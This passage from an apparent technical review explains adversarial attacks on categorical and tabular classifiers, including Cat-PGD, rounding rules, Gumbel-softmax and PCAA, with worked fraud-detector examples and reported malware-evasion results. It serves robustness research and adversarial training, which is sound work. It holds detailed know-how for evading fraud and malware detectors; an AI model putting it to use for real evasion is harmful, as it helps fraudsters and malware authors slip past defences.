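The simplex also removes the difference between the original detector and the rewritten one from the previous section, which gave different scores only for invalid vectors. The device entries now always sum to 1, so the two detectors give the same score everywhere. For a linear model, the score of a blend is the weighted average of the scores of the records it blends, so without a budget no blend can score lower than the best valid record. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because its score for a blend can lie outside the range of its scores at the corners.

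### Projecting onto the simplex

After a gradient step, the entries of a feature usually no longer sum to 1, and some may be negative. The attack needs the nearest point of the simplex. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof of an exact method that needs little more than sorting:

1. Sort the entries from largest to smallest, as u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ u_D.
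2. Find the largest j for which u_j + (1 − (u₁ + … + u_j)) / j is positive, and call it ρ.
3. Set λ = (1 − (u₁ + … + u_ρ)) / ρ.
4. Add λ to every original entry and replace negative results with 0.

For (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0), which is already sorted, the test in step 2 gives

- j = 1: 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) / 1 = 1.0,
- j = 2: 0.5 + (1 − 1.4) / 2 = 0.3,
- j = 3: 0.2 + (1 − 1.6) / 3 = 0,
- j = 4: 0 + (1 − 1.6) / 4 = −0.15.

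The last positive value is at j = 2, so ρ = 2 and λ = −0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry and setting the negative result to zero gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0).

All the entries that stay positive shift by the same amount, because if one had shifted further than another, moving a little weight between the two would bring the result closer to the starting point. Dividing each entry by the total, 1.6, would also produce a point on the simplex, (0.56, 0.31, 0.13, 0), but its distance from the starting point would be 0.39 instead of 0.35.

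The projection shifts every entry by the same amount, so it never changes which entry is the largest. It also produces exact zeros, and it returns a one-hot vector whenever the largest entry exceeds the next by 1 or more. An attack on a linear model with no budget constraint therefore usually ends at a valid record without rounding.

### Cat-PGD: adding the budget

Cat-PGD, the attack that Kireev and colleagues built on this relaxation, also limits the record to the attacker's budget. The cost of a relaxed record is the weighted L1 length from the first section, so each category adds cost in proportion to its weight. A record that is 60% paid email costs 60% of $5, or $3. The relaxed records within the budget form a cost ball, and the attack must keep the record inside both the ball and the simplices.

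Projecting onto the cost ball alone is easy. Each column's change shrinks towards zero by μ times the column's price, where μ is just large enough to bring the total cost down to the budget. The original category's column has a price of zero, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

Applying the two projections one after the other leaves entries that don't sum to 1, because the cost ball projection removes weight from the new categories without returning it to the original one. Cat-PGD therefore uses Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between the two projections and, before each one, adds back the displacement that the same projection caused in the previous round. These corrections make the algorithm approach the nearest point that satisfies both constraints, whereas plain alternation would find a point that satisfies both but isn't necessarily the nearest.

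The complete attack starts with no change and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current relaxed record, and move along it.
2. Project each categorical feature onto its simplex.
3. Project the whole record onto the cost ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with Dykstra's corrections, before taking the next gradient step.

Kireev and colleagues use 20 gradient steps, each followed by 20 rounds of projection.

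The table shows one gradient step on the fraud detector with a budget of $5. Past purchases stay fixed at two, and the step size is chosen so that each column moves by the negative of its contribution.

| Stage | Device columns | Email columns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | (0, 0.40, 0.50, −0.30) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.60) | not yet valid |
| On the simplices | (0.03, 0.43, 0.53, 0) | (0.17, 0.27, 0.57) | $8.23 |
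| On the cost ball | (0.03, 0.34, 0.47, 0) | (0.17, 0.11, 0.31) | $5.00 |
| After 20 rounds | (0.18, 0.32, 0.50, 0) | (0.54, 0.21, 0.25) | $5.00 |

The email entries sum to only 0.59 after the first round, 0.74 after the second and 0.9999 after the twentieth, since each round removes a little over a third of the remaining error. This steady shrinkage is typical for flat-sided sets like these. *Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent* (Tibshirani, 2017) draws on existing theory in which the error for such sets eventually falls by at least a constant factor per round. Cat-PGD ends on the cost ball, so its output can miss the simplex slightly if it runs too few rounds.

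The record in the last row, reached after one step, scores −0.08. Further steps move the device entirely to desktop and shift the email from the expensive work address towards the paid one. The attack ends with a desktop and an email address that is 60% paid and 40% free. This record costs $2 + $3 = $5 and scores 0.2 − 0.5 + (0.6 × −0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) − 0.3 = −0.46.

### Keeping only the cost ball

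In an earlier relaxation, from Kireev and colleagues' paper on cost and utility, the only constraint is the budget. It uses the cruder cost from the first section, which is half the L1 length times the lowest cost of changing the feature. This makes the projection simple, but without a simplex constraint, a feature's entries need not sum to 1 and can even be negative.

On the fraud detector, the result is absurd. The cheapest change of device costs $1, so a $5 budget lets the device columns move by a total of 10. The attack does best by lowering the android column from 1 to −9, for a score of 1.7 − 10 = −8.3. The rewritten detector, which treats every real transaction as the original does, would give −18.3. In the later paper, Kireev and colleagues describe the earlier relaxation as allowing any non-negative entries. With that restriction, the attack would set android to 0 and desktop to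 9, for a score of −3.8.

Anyone who reimplements this method should also check the scaling in the projection algorithm. As printed, the algorithm assigns each one-hot column the full cost of the cheapest change, omitting the factor of one half in the cost formula. Changing a category changes two columns, so the printed version counts the cost twice and can rule out attacks within the attacker's budget.

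### Training TabNet against relaxed attacks

Kireev and colleagues designed both relaxations for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked records regenerated throughout training. Graph search takes 1 to 10 seconds per example, which is too slow for this, especially as their networks for card transactions trained for up to 400 passes over the data. Cat-PGD needs 20 gradient computations per record and can process a batch of 2,048 records at once.

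Training can also use the relaxed records without rounding them. A network that resists every point in the relaxed set also resists every valid record within the budget, because the relaxed set contains them all. However, the network uses some of its capacity to resist blends that no attacker could submit, and it wastes more capacity as the relaxation gets looser.

To compare the two relaxations, Kireev and colleagues used each to train TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, against a range of budgets on three datasets. They attacked each network with the graph search, which changes only actual records, so the resulting accuracies don't involve fractional inputs. Networks trained with Cat-PGD were more accurate in every setting, both on unchanged records and under attack. The gain was larger on unchanged records, as one would expect if the older method made the networks ignore useful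 information to guard against impossible inputs.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simplex, because the older method also assigned every email domain the price of the cheapest one. Part of the improvement must come from letting the network use expensive domains that fraudsters rarely buy as evidence against fraud. Kireev and colleagues emphasise this explanation. An experiment that changed only the relaxation or only the prices would show how much each contributes.

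The paper's appendix compares Cat-PGD with ordinary training. All figures are accuracies on datasets with equal numbers of each class, so guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary training, unchanged records | Ordinary training, under attack | Cat-PGD, unchanged records | Cat-PGD, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions (IEEECIS) | $10 | 79.0 | 40.1 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
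| Bank account applications (BAF) | $1 | 75.5 | 48.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| Simulated card purchases (Credit) | $100 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 72.6 |

Training with Cat-PGD lowers ordinary accuracy by between four and five points on IEEECIS and BAF, and raises accuracy under attack by 32.5 and 22.1 points respectively. On Credit, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 10.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.0. Cat-PGD training gives higher average accuracy than ordinary training once attackers are active in about 11% of cases on IEEECIS, 17% on BAF and 84% on Credit. A bank with the Credit dataset would therefore probably do better with the ordinary network.

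A simpler defence to compare against is hiding every feature that the attacker can change. In the earlier paper, this gave 68.5% accuracy on IEEECIS, which no attack of the assumed kind can reduce. Cat-PGD's 72.6% is better, but the margin is only approximate because the two papers prepared the data differently.

With large budgets, training for too long also reduced robustness. When Kireev and colleagues trained on IEEECIS with a budget of $100, accuracy under attack on the test set rose from 51.5% after one pass to 61.2% after 15, then fell to 52.1% after 30. They therefore trained for fewer passes. If they used the test set to decide when to stop, the reported accuracies for large budgets are slightly too high.

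### Rounding binary features

Someone testing a classifier, rather than training it, needs actual records, so they have to convert the relaxed solution into a record. The early work on this came from malware detection, where features are typically flags that indicate whether a program contains some element.

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, represented Windows programs by 22,761 flags, one for each system function that a program might call. To avoid breaking the malware, their attacker could only add calls. The attack took 50 sign-gradient steps of 0.02 and then rounded in one of two ways. Deterministic rounding set a flag to 1 if its value exceeded a fixed threshold. Randomised rounding drew a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each flag, so a value of 0.7 became 1 with 70% probability. Both methods restored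 any original flag that the attack had removed, and both returned the original program if the loss after rounding was lower than at the start.

They trained one network normally and others against each attack, then measured how often malware evaded each network. The last column is for an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which is designed to raise the network's output for the harmless class.

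| Network trained against | No attack | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | Grosse and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 35.0% |

Rounding barely weakened these attacks against the undefended network, partly because 50 steps of 0.02 add up to 1, so a flag whose gradient never changes sign reaches 0 or 1 without rounding, and partly because the attacker could add as many calls as needed. The network trained against deterministic rounding looks secure when tested with the same attack, but a different attack evades it 99.2% of the time. Randomised rounding produced a more robust network, probably because it generated more varied examples. Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimate that this network trained on about four times as many distinct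 malicious programs as the undefended one, compared with 2.6 times for deterministic rounding. It also flagged more harmless programs, 11.8% compared with 8.2%.

Rounding weakens attacks far more when they try to change as little as possible. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested this on Android apps with 10,000 flags. They compared the two older rules with their own, prioritised rounding, which starts from the original app and switches flags one at a time, beginning with those the attack moved furthest. It scores the app after each switch and stops as soon as the detector accepts it.

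They rounded the outputs of the Carlini and Wagner attack and of sigma-zero, an attack that minimises the number of changed features. The table gives success rates and includes only the better of the two older rules in each case.

| Detector | Carlini and Wagner, older rule | Carlini and Wagner, prioritised | Sigma-zero, older rule | Sigma-zero, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% | 100% |
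| Trained with randomised rounding | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| Mixture training plus an attack detector | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

The gap is widest for the Carlini and Wagner attack because it makes many small fractional changes. A threshold of 0.5 rounds them all back to their original values, just as decoding undid the single gradient step in the previous section. An evaluator who used that attack with an older rounding rule would have reported that the best-defended detector resists more than 90% of attacks. Switching to a better rounding rule, with no other change, more than quadruples the success rate.

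Jafari and Shameli-Sendi went further with an attack that rounds its candidate as it runs, keeps the best rounded result, and adjusts how far past the decision boundary it aims. Against the same detector, it succeeded 94.56% of the time with no limit on changes and 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten. Earlier evaluations with 15 gradient attacks had put the success rate below 16.55%.

### Rounding a category under a budget

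Any combination of 0s and 1s is a valid set of flags, but a one-hot category must have exactly one 1, so rounding its columns separately can produce an invalid encoding. Suppose the relaxed encoding of an email address is 0.6 paid and 0.4 free. Drawing each column independently gives exactly one 1 only 52% of the time. Otherwise, the address is both paid and free, or neither. The rounding rule therefore has to choose one category for the whole feature.

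Four rounding rules are common or easy to adapt. The simplest picks the largest entry for each feature. The second draws each category at random with probability equal to its weight, and the attacker repeats the draw many times and keeps the best record within budget. The third scores every combination of the top few categories of each feature. With two categories per feature, that means 1,024 records for ten features and about a million for 20. Random draws scale better but can miss a particular combination. If ten features are each split 60 to 40, only 0.6% of draws pick the heavier category in every feature. The fourth rule, repair, starts from a rounded record that is over budget and replaces changes with ones that use less of the budget until the record is within it. It then uses any remaining budget for further changes.

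The Cat-PGD solution for $5, a desktop with a 60% paid address, defeats all four:

- The largest entry is paid, and a desktop with a paid address costs $7.
- A random draw gives that same record 60% of the time. Otherwise it gives a desktop with a free address, which costs $2 but scores 0.2, so the detector still flags it.
- The top two email categories are paid and free, which lead to the same two records.
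- Repair can go back to the free address and spend the remaining $3 on an extra purchase, but the score is still 0.05.

They fail because no record within the $5 budget succeeds. The attacker can reach only eight records, including the original, and the lowest score among them is 0.05. On average, the random draws cost 0.6 × $7 + 0.4 × $2 = $5 and score 0.6 × −0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.46, the same as the relaxed blend. The $7 record provides the low score and the $2 record brings the average cost down to $5, but the attacker can submit only one of them.

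The simplex is the tightest relaxation only for the categories themselves. Cat-PGD limits the average cost of a blend, so it allows blends that include records the attacker can't afford. The convex hull of the eight affordable records would be tighter, and no point in it scores below 0.05. But building that hull generally requires a list of the affordable records, and anyone with that list could score them directly. Averaging also allows blends that include impossible changes. Since $10,000 stands in for an infinite cost, Cat-PGD with a $100 budget can still give 1% of the weight to an email domain that no longer accepts new users.

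This solution splits only one feature, and for a linear score there is always an optimal relaxed solution that splits at most one. Choosing one value per feature to lower a linear score as far as possible within a budget is a known problem in operations research. *The Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem* defines it as an ordinary knapsack problem, which packs the most valuable items into a limited capacity, except that the items come in groups and exactly one must be chosen from each group. With n features, the relaxed problem has n conditions that weights sum to 1, plus one for the budget, so linear programming theory guarantees an optimal solution with at most n + 1 non-zero weights. Each feature needs at least one of them, so at most one feature can have two. If the features are binary flags that each use a separate amount of the budget, the problem is the ordinary knapsack, whose relaxation,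 as *The colored knapsack problem* (2026) notes, always has an optimal solution with at most one fractional item.

Rounding that one feature well can still be difficult. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark* (2025), a study of algorithms for conserving biodiversity, lists the multiple-choice problem as NP-hard even with only two items per group, so no known method solves every case quickly. But when the prices are whole dollars and the budget is modest, a table-filling method called dynamic programming finds the exact answer. The number of steps is proportional to the budget times the number of groups times the number of items in each, according to *Multiple Choice Knapsack Problem*, a page of study notes by congyu711. A tester with a linear model may therefore not need a relaxation. Neural networks have no equivalent rule, and a relaxed attack on one can leave many features split.

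The gap between relaxed and valid attacks opens and closes as the budget grows:

| Budget | Best relaxed record | Score | Best valid record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | desktop, free | 0.20 | the same | 0.20 |
| $3 | desktop, 20% paid | −0.02 | desktop, free | 0.20 |
| $5 | desktop, 60% paid | −0.46 | desktop, free, one extra purchase | 0.05 |
| $6 | desktop, 80% paid | −0.68 | other, paid | −0.10 |
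| $7 | desktop, paid | −0.90 | the same | −0.90 |
| $10 | desktop, work | −1.20 | the same | −1.20 |

At $6 a valid attack exists, an "other" device with a paid address, but most of the rounding rules miss it. It costs a dollar less than the running example, a desktop with a paid address. The relaxed solution gives "other" no weight, because half Android and half desktop also costs $1 and lowers the score by 0.75, compared with 0.70 for "other". Desktop is therefore the largest entry, the result of every random draw, and the only candidate with non-zero weight. Repair finds the attack if it is allowed to switch to any cheaper category, not only back to the original one. It starts from the $7 record and replaces desktop with "other", which saves a dollar and gives a score of −0.10.

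Prioritised rounding adapts to categories in a similar way. The attacker ranks the features by how much weight has moved away from the original category, then switches their categories one at a time, checking the score and the cost after each switch. Here too, the attacker would need to be able to consider categories with no weight.

### What a relaxed optimum proves

The relaxed set contains every valid record within the budget, so the lowest relaxed score can't be higher than the lowest valid one. If the best relaxed attack fails, every valid attack fails too. With a budget of $2, the lowest relaxed score is 0.2, which proves that no one can evade the fraud detector for $2 or less. A successful relaxed attack doesn't prove that the detector can be evaded unless rounding produces a valid record that also succeeds.

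A tighter relaxation can prove the detector secure against larger budgets. The cheapest valid evasion costs $6, so the detector is secure for any budget below that. The simplices with the cost ball can prove this only for budgets up to about $2.91, where the relaxed score reaches zero. The older cost ball, without simplices, can prove it only up to $0.85.

The proof also requires the true global optimum. For a linear model, PGD reaches it with enough steps. For a neural network, PGD may stop at a local optimum, where every small change is worse for the attacker. Suppose another detector treats a desktop or a work address alone as slightly suspicious, but both together as a normal office purchase. Its score is 1 + a + b − 4ab, where a is the weight on desktop and b is the weight on the work address. At a = b = 0, increasing either weight raises the score, so PGD stays there and finds no attack.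 Setting both weights to 1 gives a score of −1, which evades detection. PGD does find this attack if it starts with both weights above 0.25, which is a good reason to run it from several random starting points. In a network with hundreds of columns, however, a tester cannot know whether the starting points were enough.

A failed PGD attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even before rounding. In the paper on cost and utility, Kireev and colleagues attacked TabNet with a version of PGD that converted its results into actual categories, using 100 and 1,000 steps. Their greedy graph search succeeded more often and found cheaper attacks at every budget they tried. Because that version of PGD used the loose cost ball, the result doesn't show how Cat-PGD with careful rounding would compare.

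## Optimising probabilities over categories

The attacks in the previous section give the classifier a blend of categories and turn it into an actual record only at the end. An attacker can instead treat the same numbers as probabilities and draw records from them, so that in principle the classifier never has to score a blend. With device entries of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), each drawn transaction is equally likely to come from an Android phone or a desktop. The attacker scores the drawn records and adjusts the probabilities so that records with a high loss are drawn more often.

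### Averaging losses instead of categories

Let π_ij be the probability that feature i takes value j, and suppose the attacker draws each feature independently. The expected loss is a sum over all possible records, each weighted by the product of its features' probabilities:

L(π) = Σ ℓ(f(x′), y) × π₁(x′₁) × … × π_n(x′_n).

Every term contains exactly one probability belonging to feature i. With the other features' distributions held fixed, the expected loss is therefore

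Σ_j π_ij × (average loss when feature i has value j),

which is linear in the probabilities of feature i. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the attacker loses nothing by moving all of the feature's probability to the value with the highest average loss. Repeating this for each feature in turn produces an actual record whose loss is at least as high as the expected loss at the start. Without a budget, some best solution is therefore always an actual record.

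The same argument applies to the score, which the attacker wants to lower. Suppose the fraud detector's attacker picks Android or desktop with equal probability, picks a free or work address with equal probability, and leaves the number of purchases at two. The expected score is 0.25. Fixing the device at desktop lowers it to −0.5, and then fixing the email at work lowers it to −1.2.

Relaxation and expected losses agree on the fraud detector because it is linear. They disagree on a detector with one two-category feature, encoded as (v₁, v₂), and the score

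|v₁ − v₂| − 0.5.

A detector built from a neural network with two hidden units can score both real categories, (1, 0) and (0, 1), at 0.5 and the halfway point (0.5, 0.5) at −0.5. It then flags every record that can exist. A relaxed attack starting from (1, 0) follows the gradient to the halfway point and appears to evade detection, but rounding that point either way gives a flagged record. The expected score of a category drawn from the probabilities is 0.5 whatever the probabilities are, which correctly shows that the attacker has nothing to gain.

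The expected loss can still have local optima, because it is linear in each feature's probabilities separately but not in all of them together. In the previous section's example, the score formula 1 + a + b − 4ab is the same whether a and b are weights or probabilities, so an attacker who starts at a = b = 0 is still stuck there.

### A budget that holds with high probability

He, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training*, built an attack on this idea, which they call PCAA. It looks for the distribution with the highest expected loss, subject to

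Pr(more than ε features change) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small probability. Their formula has "at least ε" in place of "more than ε", but their description of it says "larger than", and under the printed version a budget of one change would rule out almost any change.

This constraint is stricter than Cat-PGD's limit on the average cost. If it limited dollars instead of changes, it would reject Cat-PGD's $5 solution from the previous section, because 60% of the draws cost $7.

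A share δ of the draws may still exceed the budget, so the best distribution can be a mixture. For the fraud detector with purchases fixed at two, a budget of one change and δ = 0.1, the best valid record is a desktop with the original email, which scores 0.2. The attacker can lower the expected score to 0.06 by always choosing the desktop and using a work address in 10% of draws. The draws with a work address evade detection but contain two changes. At least one such record will almost certainly appear among 100 draws, so a tester who skipped the budget check would report a success that the budget doesn't allow. PCAA discards draws with too many changes before it counts successes.

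The tail probability is awkward to optimise, so PCAA replaces it with a sum of cross-entropies. If q_i is the probability that feature i changes, its cross-entropy is −log(1 − q_i). The attack then maximises

expected loss − λ × max(0, Σ −log(1 − q_i) − ζ),

where ζ is a threshold and λ sets the strength of the penalty. He, Xu and colleagues justify the replacement by saying that the cross-entropy measures the probability of a change. That is nearly true for small probabilities, since 0.05 gives 0.051. But 0.9 gives 2.30, and a certain change gives infinity.

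Because the features are independent, the sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability that no feature changes. Keeping it below ζ therefore requires at least a share e^(−ζ) of the draws to be the original record, but barely limits how many features change in the other draws. Changing one feature with 99% probability gives a sum of 4.61, and changing five features with 60% probability each gives 4.58. The first distribution never exceeds a budget of one change, while the second exceeds it in 91% of draws. A tester cannot reliably work out ζ from the budget, and so has to try several values and rely on the final check.

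### Drawing categories with Gumbel noise

To improve the probabilities, the attack needs the gradient of the expected loss. Summing over every possible record is infeasible when 20 features have 1,103 values each, as in one of PCAA's test datasets. Sampling a few records takes little computation, but a sample jumps from one category to another, so it has no useful gradient.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, get around this by separating the randomness from the probabilities. For each category, take a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u), which is called Gumbel noise. Add it to the logarithm of the category's probability and pick the category with the largest total. This selects category j with probability exactly π_j. Then replace "pick the largest" with a smooth version, the softmax:

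y_j = exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ) / Σ_k exp((log π_k + g_k) / τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a one-hot vector. Suppose the device probabilities are (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1) and the noise happens to be (1.0, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5). The totals are −0.61, −2.00, −0.31 and −2.80, so the draw is a desktop. The smooth versions are:

| Temperature | android | iphone | desktop | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
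| 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature brings samples closer to real categories but makes the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and gradually lower it, keeping it above zero.

PCAA uses these smooth samples in a loop:

1. Draw several sets of Gumbel noise and compute a smooth record from each.
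2. Average the gradients of the loss over these records.
3. Move the probabilities along that average, minus the gradient of the penalty.
4. Clip the entries to their permitted range and repeat.

After the last step it draws records from the finished distribution.

PCAA skips the projection onto the simplex and lets each entry range from 0 to a large constant C. This is harmless for the samples because the softmax cancels any common factor, but the penalty must still be computed from normalised probabilities. Otherwise, multiplying all the entries by ten would lower each feature's cross-entropy by 2.3 without changing the samples. The printed algorithm also clips incorrectly. It takes the larger of each entry and C, which would raise every entry to at least C. It should take the smaller, with a floor just above zero.

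### Fractions return during the search

At any temperature above zero, smooth samples make the classifier score fractional vectors during optimisation, which using probabilities was meant to avoid. The argument that some best solution is an actual record then no longer applies to the quantity being optimised.

In the halfway example, with equal probabilities and a temperature of 1, v₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The smooth samples have an average score of 0, and half of them score below zero, although both actual records score 0.5. The gradient therefore pulls the attacker towards equal probabilities, which wastes search effort on a weakness that doesn't exist. Drawing whole categories at the end prevents this from producing a false success. At a temperature of 0.1, only 5.5% of the samples score below zero.

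The straight-through version of the method computes the loss on the one-hot draw, then computes the gradient as if the smooth sample had gone in. The loss values therefore belong to valid encodings, but the gradient still depends on how the model behaves between categories. In the halfway example, the slope at each category points towards the middle, so an attacker who starts with most of the probability on one category still drifts towards equal probabilities.

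Jang and colleagues compared the smooth and straight-through versions on generative models of handwritten digits. With categorical variables inside the model, the smooth version reached a loss of 101.5 and the straight-through version 107.8. When the task was to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, the losses were 59.0 and 59.7, respectively. The ranking might differ in an attack, because a generative model can adapt to fractional values during training, unlike the classifier under attack.

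Recent work on tabular data has used both versions for purposes other than attacks. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026), which generates synthetic network intrusion records, uses straight-through gradients so that it outputs each discrete field as a one-hot vector. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses smooth samples so that a classifier's gradients can steer a record's categorical columns towards a different decision. Its purpose is to explain decisions, but an attacker could use the same mechanism with little modification.

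The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, is older and avoids fractions in both directions. It draws actual records and multiplies each one's loss by the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, and the average is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. In the halfway example, where the loss is the same for both categories, it correctly averages to zero. It uses only the model's outputs, so it would also work on a black-box model or on decision trees, which have no useful gradients. However, its estimates are noisy. Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which makes the estimator hard to use with long one-hot vectors. In their digit experiments, it scored 110.6 on the first task and 73.1 on the second, worse than the smooth version on both.

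### The earlier Gumbel Attack

PCAA solves a new optimisation problem for every record. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had used the same kind of noise to train an attacker once and reuse it. Its Gumbel Attack uses two neural networks. One ranks a record's features by how much hiding them would disturb the classifier, and the other ranks the possible replacement values for each feature. During training, both networks produce smooth samples, which mix the learned vectors of several words or characters. At attack time, the method uses no noise or mixing. It gives each of the k highest-ranked features its highest-ranked value, so the output is always a valid record.

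Yang and colleagues tested Gumbel Attack on three text classifiers. It was the fastest method they compared, even counting its training time, spread over the test records. Their Greedy Attack, which scores individual changes directly, fooled the models more often. With two words changed in each film review, the classifier's accuracy fell by 75% under Greedy Attack and by 25% under Gumbel Attack. Gumbel Attack's examples kept about the same success rate when applied to a different model. For the film reviews, the second network needed preliminary training on directly scored changes, because the Gumbel gradients alone were too noisy for the limited data.

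Applying this design to tables takes some care, because its first network hides a feature by replacing it with a reference value that contributes nothing to the classification, such as blank padding in a text. Device types and email addresses usually have no such value. In the fraud detector, for example, even the device "other" adds 0.3 to the score.

### PCAA on intrusion, news and gene data

He, Xu and colleagues tested PCAA on three classifiers, which use intrusion, news and gene data. The intrusion data has 20 features with 1,103 possible values each. In the news data, the attacker replaces characters in short articles, with 70 characters to choose from. The gene data has 60 positions with five possible values each. They compared PCAA with search methods that score actual records. The full search picks the most influential features and then tries every combination of their values. The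 greedy attack sets one chosen feature at a time, and the gradient-guided version saves time by using gradients to choose the features. The table gives success rates in per cent and average running times in seconds.

| Data | Attack | 1 change | 2 changes | 5 changes | Time, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Full search | 66.1 | 81.2 | – | over 10 hours |
| | Greedy | 66.1 | 71.3 | 91.1 | 43.2 |
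| | Gradient-guided greedy | 41.5 | 63.7 | 82.4 | 4.56 |
| | PCAA | 60.6 | 77.5 | 94.6 | 6.54 |
| News | Full search | 41.2 | 67.4 | – | over 10 hours |
| | Greedy | 41.2 | 60.7 | 86.7 | 15.9 |
| | Gradient-guided greedy | 32.4 | 41.3 | 72.3 | 0.86 |
| | PCAA | 47.3 | 61.5 | 87.4 | 8.92 |
| Gene | Full search | 72.1 | 75.8 | 90.9 | 8.25 |
| | Greedy | 72.1 | 74.4 | 83.7 | 0.93 |
| | Gradient-guided greedy | 61.7 | 65.3 | 80.5 | 0.04 |
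| | PCAA | 64.3 | 71.8 | 84.7 | 1.39 |

A later conference version, *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023), gives slightly different figures for five changes on the intrusion data: 96.6% for PCAA, 91.2% for the greedy attack and 82.4% for the gradient-guided attack.

PCAA's main advantage is speed when features have many values. On the intrusion data, the greedy attack must score about 22,000 single changes before choosing which features to alter. PCAA computes a fixed number of gradients however many values there are, and its running time hardly depends on the budget. This advantage disappears on the gene data, where each feature has only five values. There, the greedy attack is faster than PCAA and almost as successful at five changes, and the full search, which takes about eight seconds, beats both.

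These datasets also differ from most tables because every feature within a dataset has the same number of possible values. The classifiers are networks designed for sequences or text. No experiment combined categorical features with amounts or counts, or penalised some changes more than others.

### How the comparison counts successes

One figure in the table looks impossible. With one change allowed on the news data, PCAA succeeds 47.3% of the time and the full search 41.2%. The full search tries every possible single change, so no attack limited to one change should beat it.

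The appendix to the PCAA paper describes the search in enough detail to show how this can happen. The search keeps the change with the highest loss, and the evaluation tests only the resulting record for misclassification. The loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The news data has four classes. Suppose one change leaves the correct class at 30% and the others at 25%, 25% and 20%. The loss is high, but the classifier still gives the right answer. Another change leaves the correct class at 40% and raises a wrong class to 45%, which is a successful attack with a lower loss. The search keeps the first change, so the evaluation records a failure. With two classes this can't happen, because the classifier is wrong exactly when the correct class falls below 50%.

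PCAA has a looser criterion for success. It draws 100 records from its distribution, discards those over budget, and succeeds if the classifier misclassifies any of the rest. If each draw has a 3% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent draws succeeds about 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues draw 100 records at each of several values of the penalty threshold ζ, which gives the attack even more chances.

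An attacker who has a copy of the model and can test records privately can legitimately try many candidates. But the search methods score far more records than PCAA draws, and the comparison doesn't count a misclassified record if the search passes over it for one with a higher loss. At five changes, PCAA leads the greedy attack by 3.5 points on the intrusion data, 0.7 on the news data and 1.0 on the gene data. Counting every misclassified record that the greedy attack scores could shrink or reverse those leads. Counting the same way for the one-change search would make it a true upper limit, so any attack that exceeded it would have a bug.

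He, Xu and colleagues plotted the final distributions for four features of the intrusion data, and one value dominated each of them. If this is typical, many of the 100 draws produce the same record, and rerunning the attack with another threshold adds more variety than drawing again.

### Training on sampled records

PCAA is fast enough to generate attacks during training. He, Xu and colleagues used it to train text classifiers on the news data and on film reviews, and compared this with ordinary training and three other defences. One defence trains on HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose single replacements. The other two work on word embeddings and were tested only on the film reviews. ASCC trains against blends of embeddings, and an older method trains against PGD attacks limited in L2 norm. The table gives error rates in per cent, and those for film reviews are for a recurrent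 network.

| Data | Training | Unchanged texts | Full search attack | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Ordinary | 8.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| | HotFlip | 14.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| | PCAA | 14.6 | 50.7 | 49.5 |
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 15.5 | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| | HotFlip | 17.4 | 75.2 | 68.1 |
| | PGD on embeddings | 32.5 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| | ASCC | 17.8 | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| | PCAA | 18.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |

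On the news data, PCAA training clearly improves on HotFlip, but the classifier still misclassifies half of the attacked articles. On the film reviews, ASCC does slightly better than PCAA training, both against the search and on unchanged texts. The other two defences do far worse under attack.

Tests on the film reviews led to a penalty threshold of ζ = 0.4. If the penalty holds the summed cross-entropy at that level, at least e^(−0.4), or 67%, of the sampled training examples are unchanged texts. This would explain why adding unchanged texts to the training mixture made little difference. The ordinary error rate fell from 18.57% to 18.27%, and the error rate under the search attack rose from 37.30% to 37.67%.

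The experiments don't show how well this defence works on tabular data. He, Xu and colleagues left out the intrusion and gene datasets, saying that each has no more than 1,000 samples, but elsewhere they report 242,467 and 3,190 records for them.

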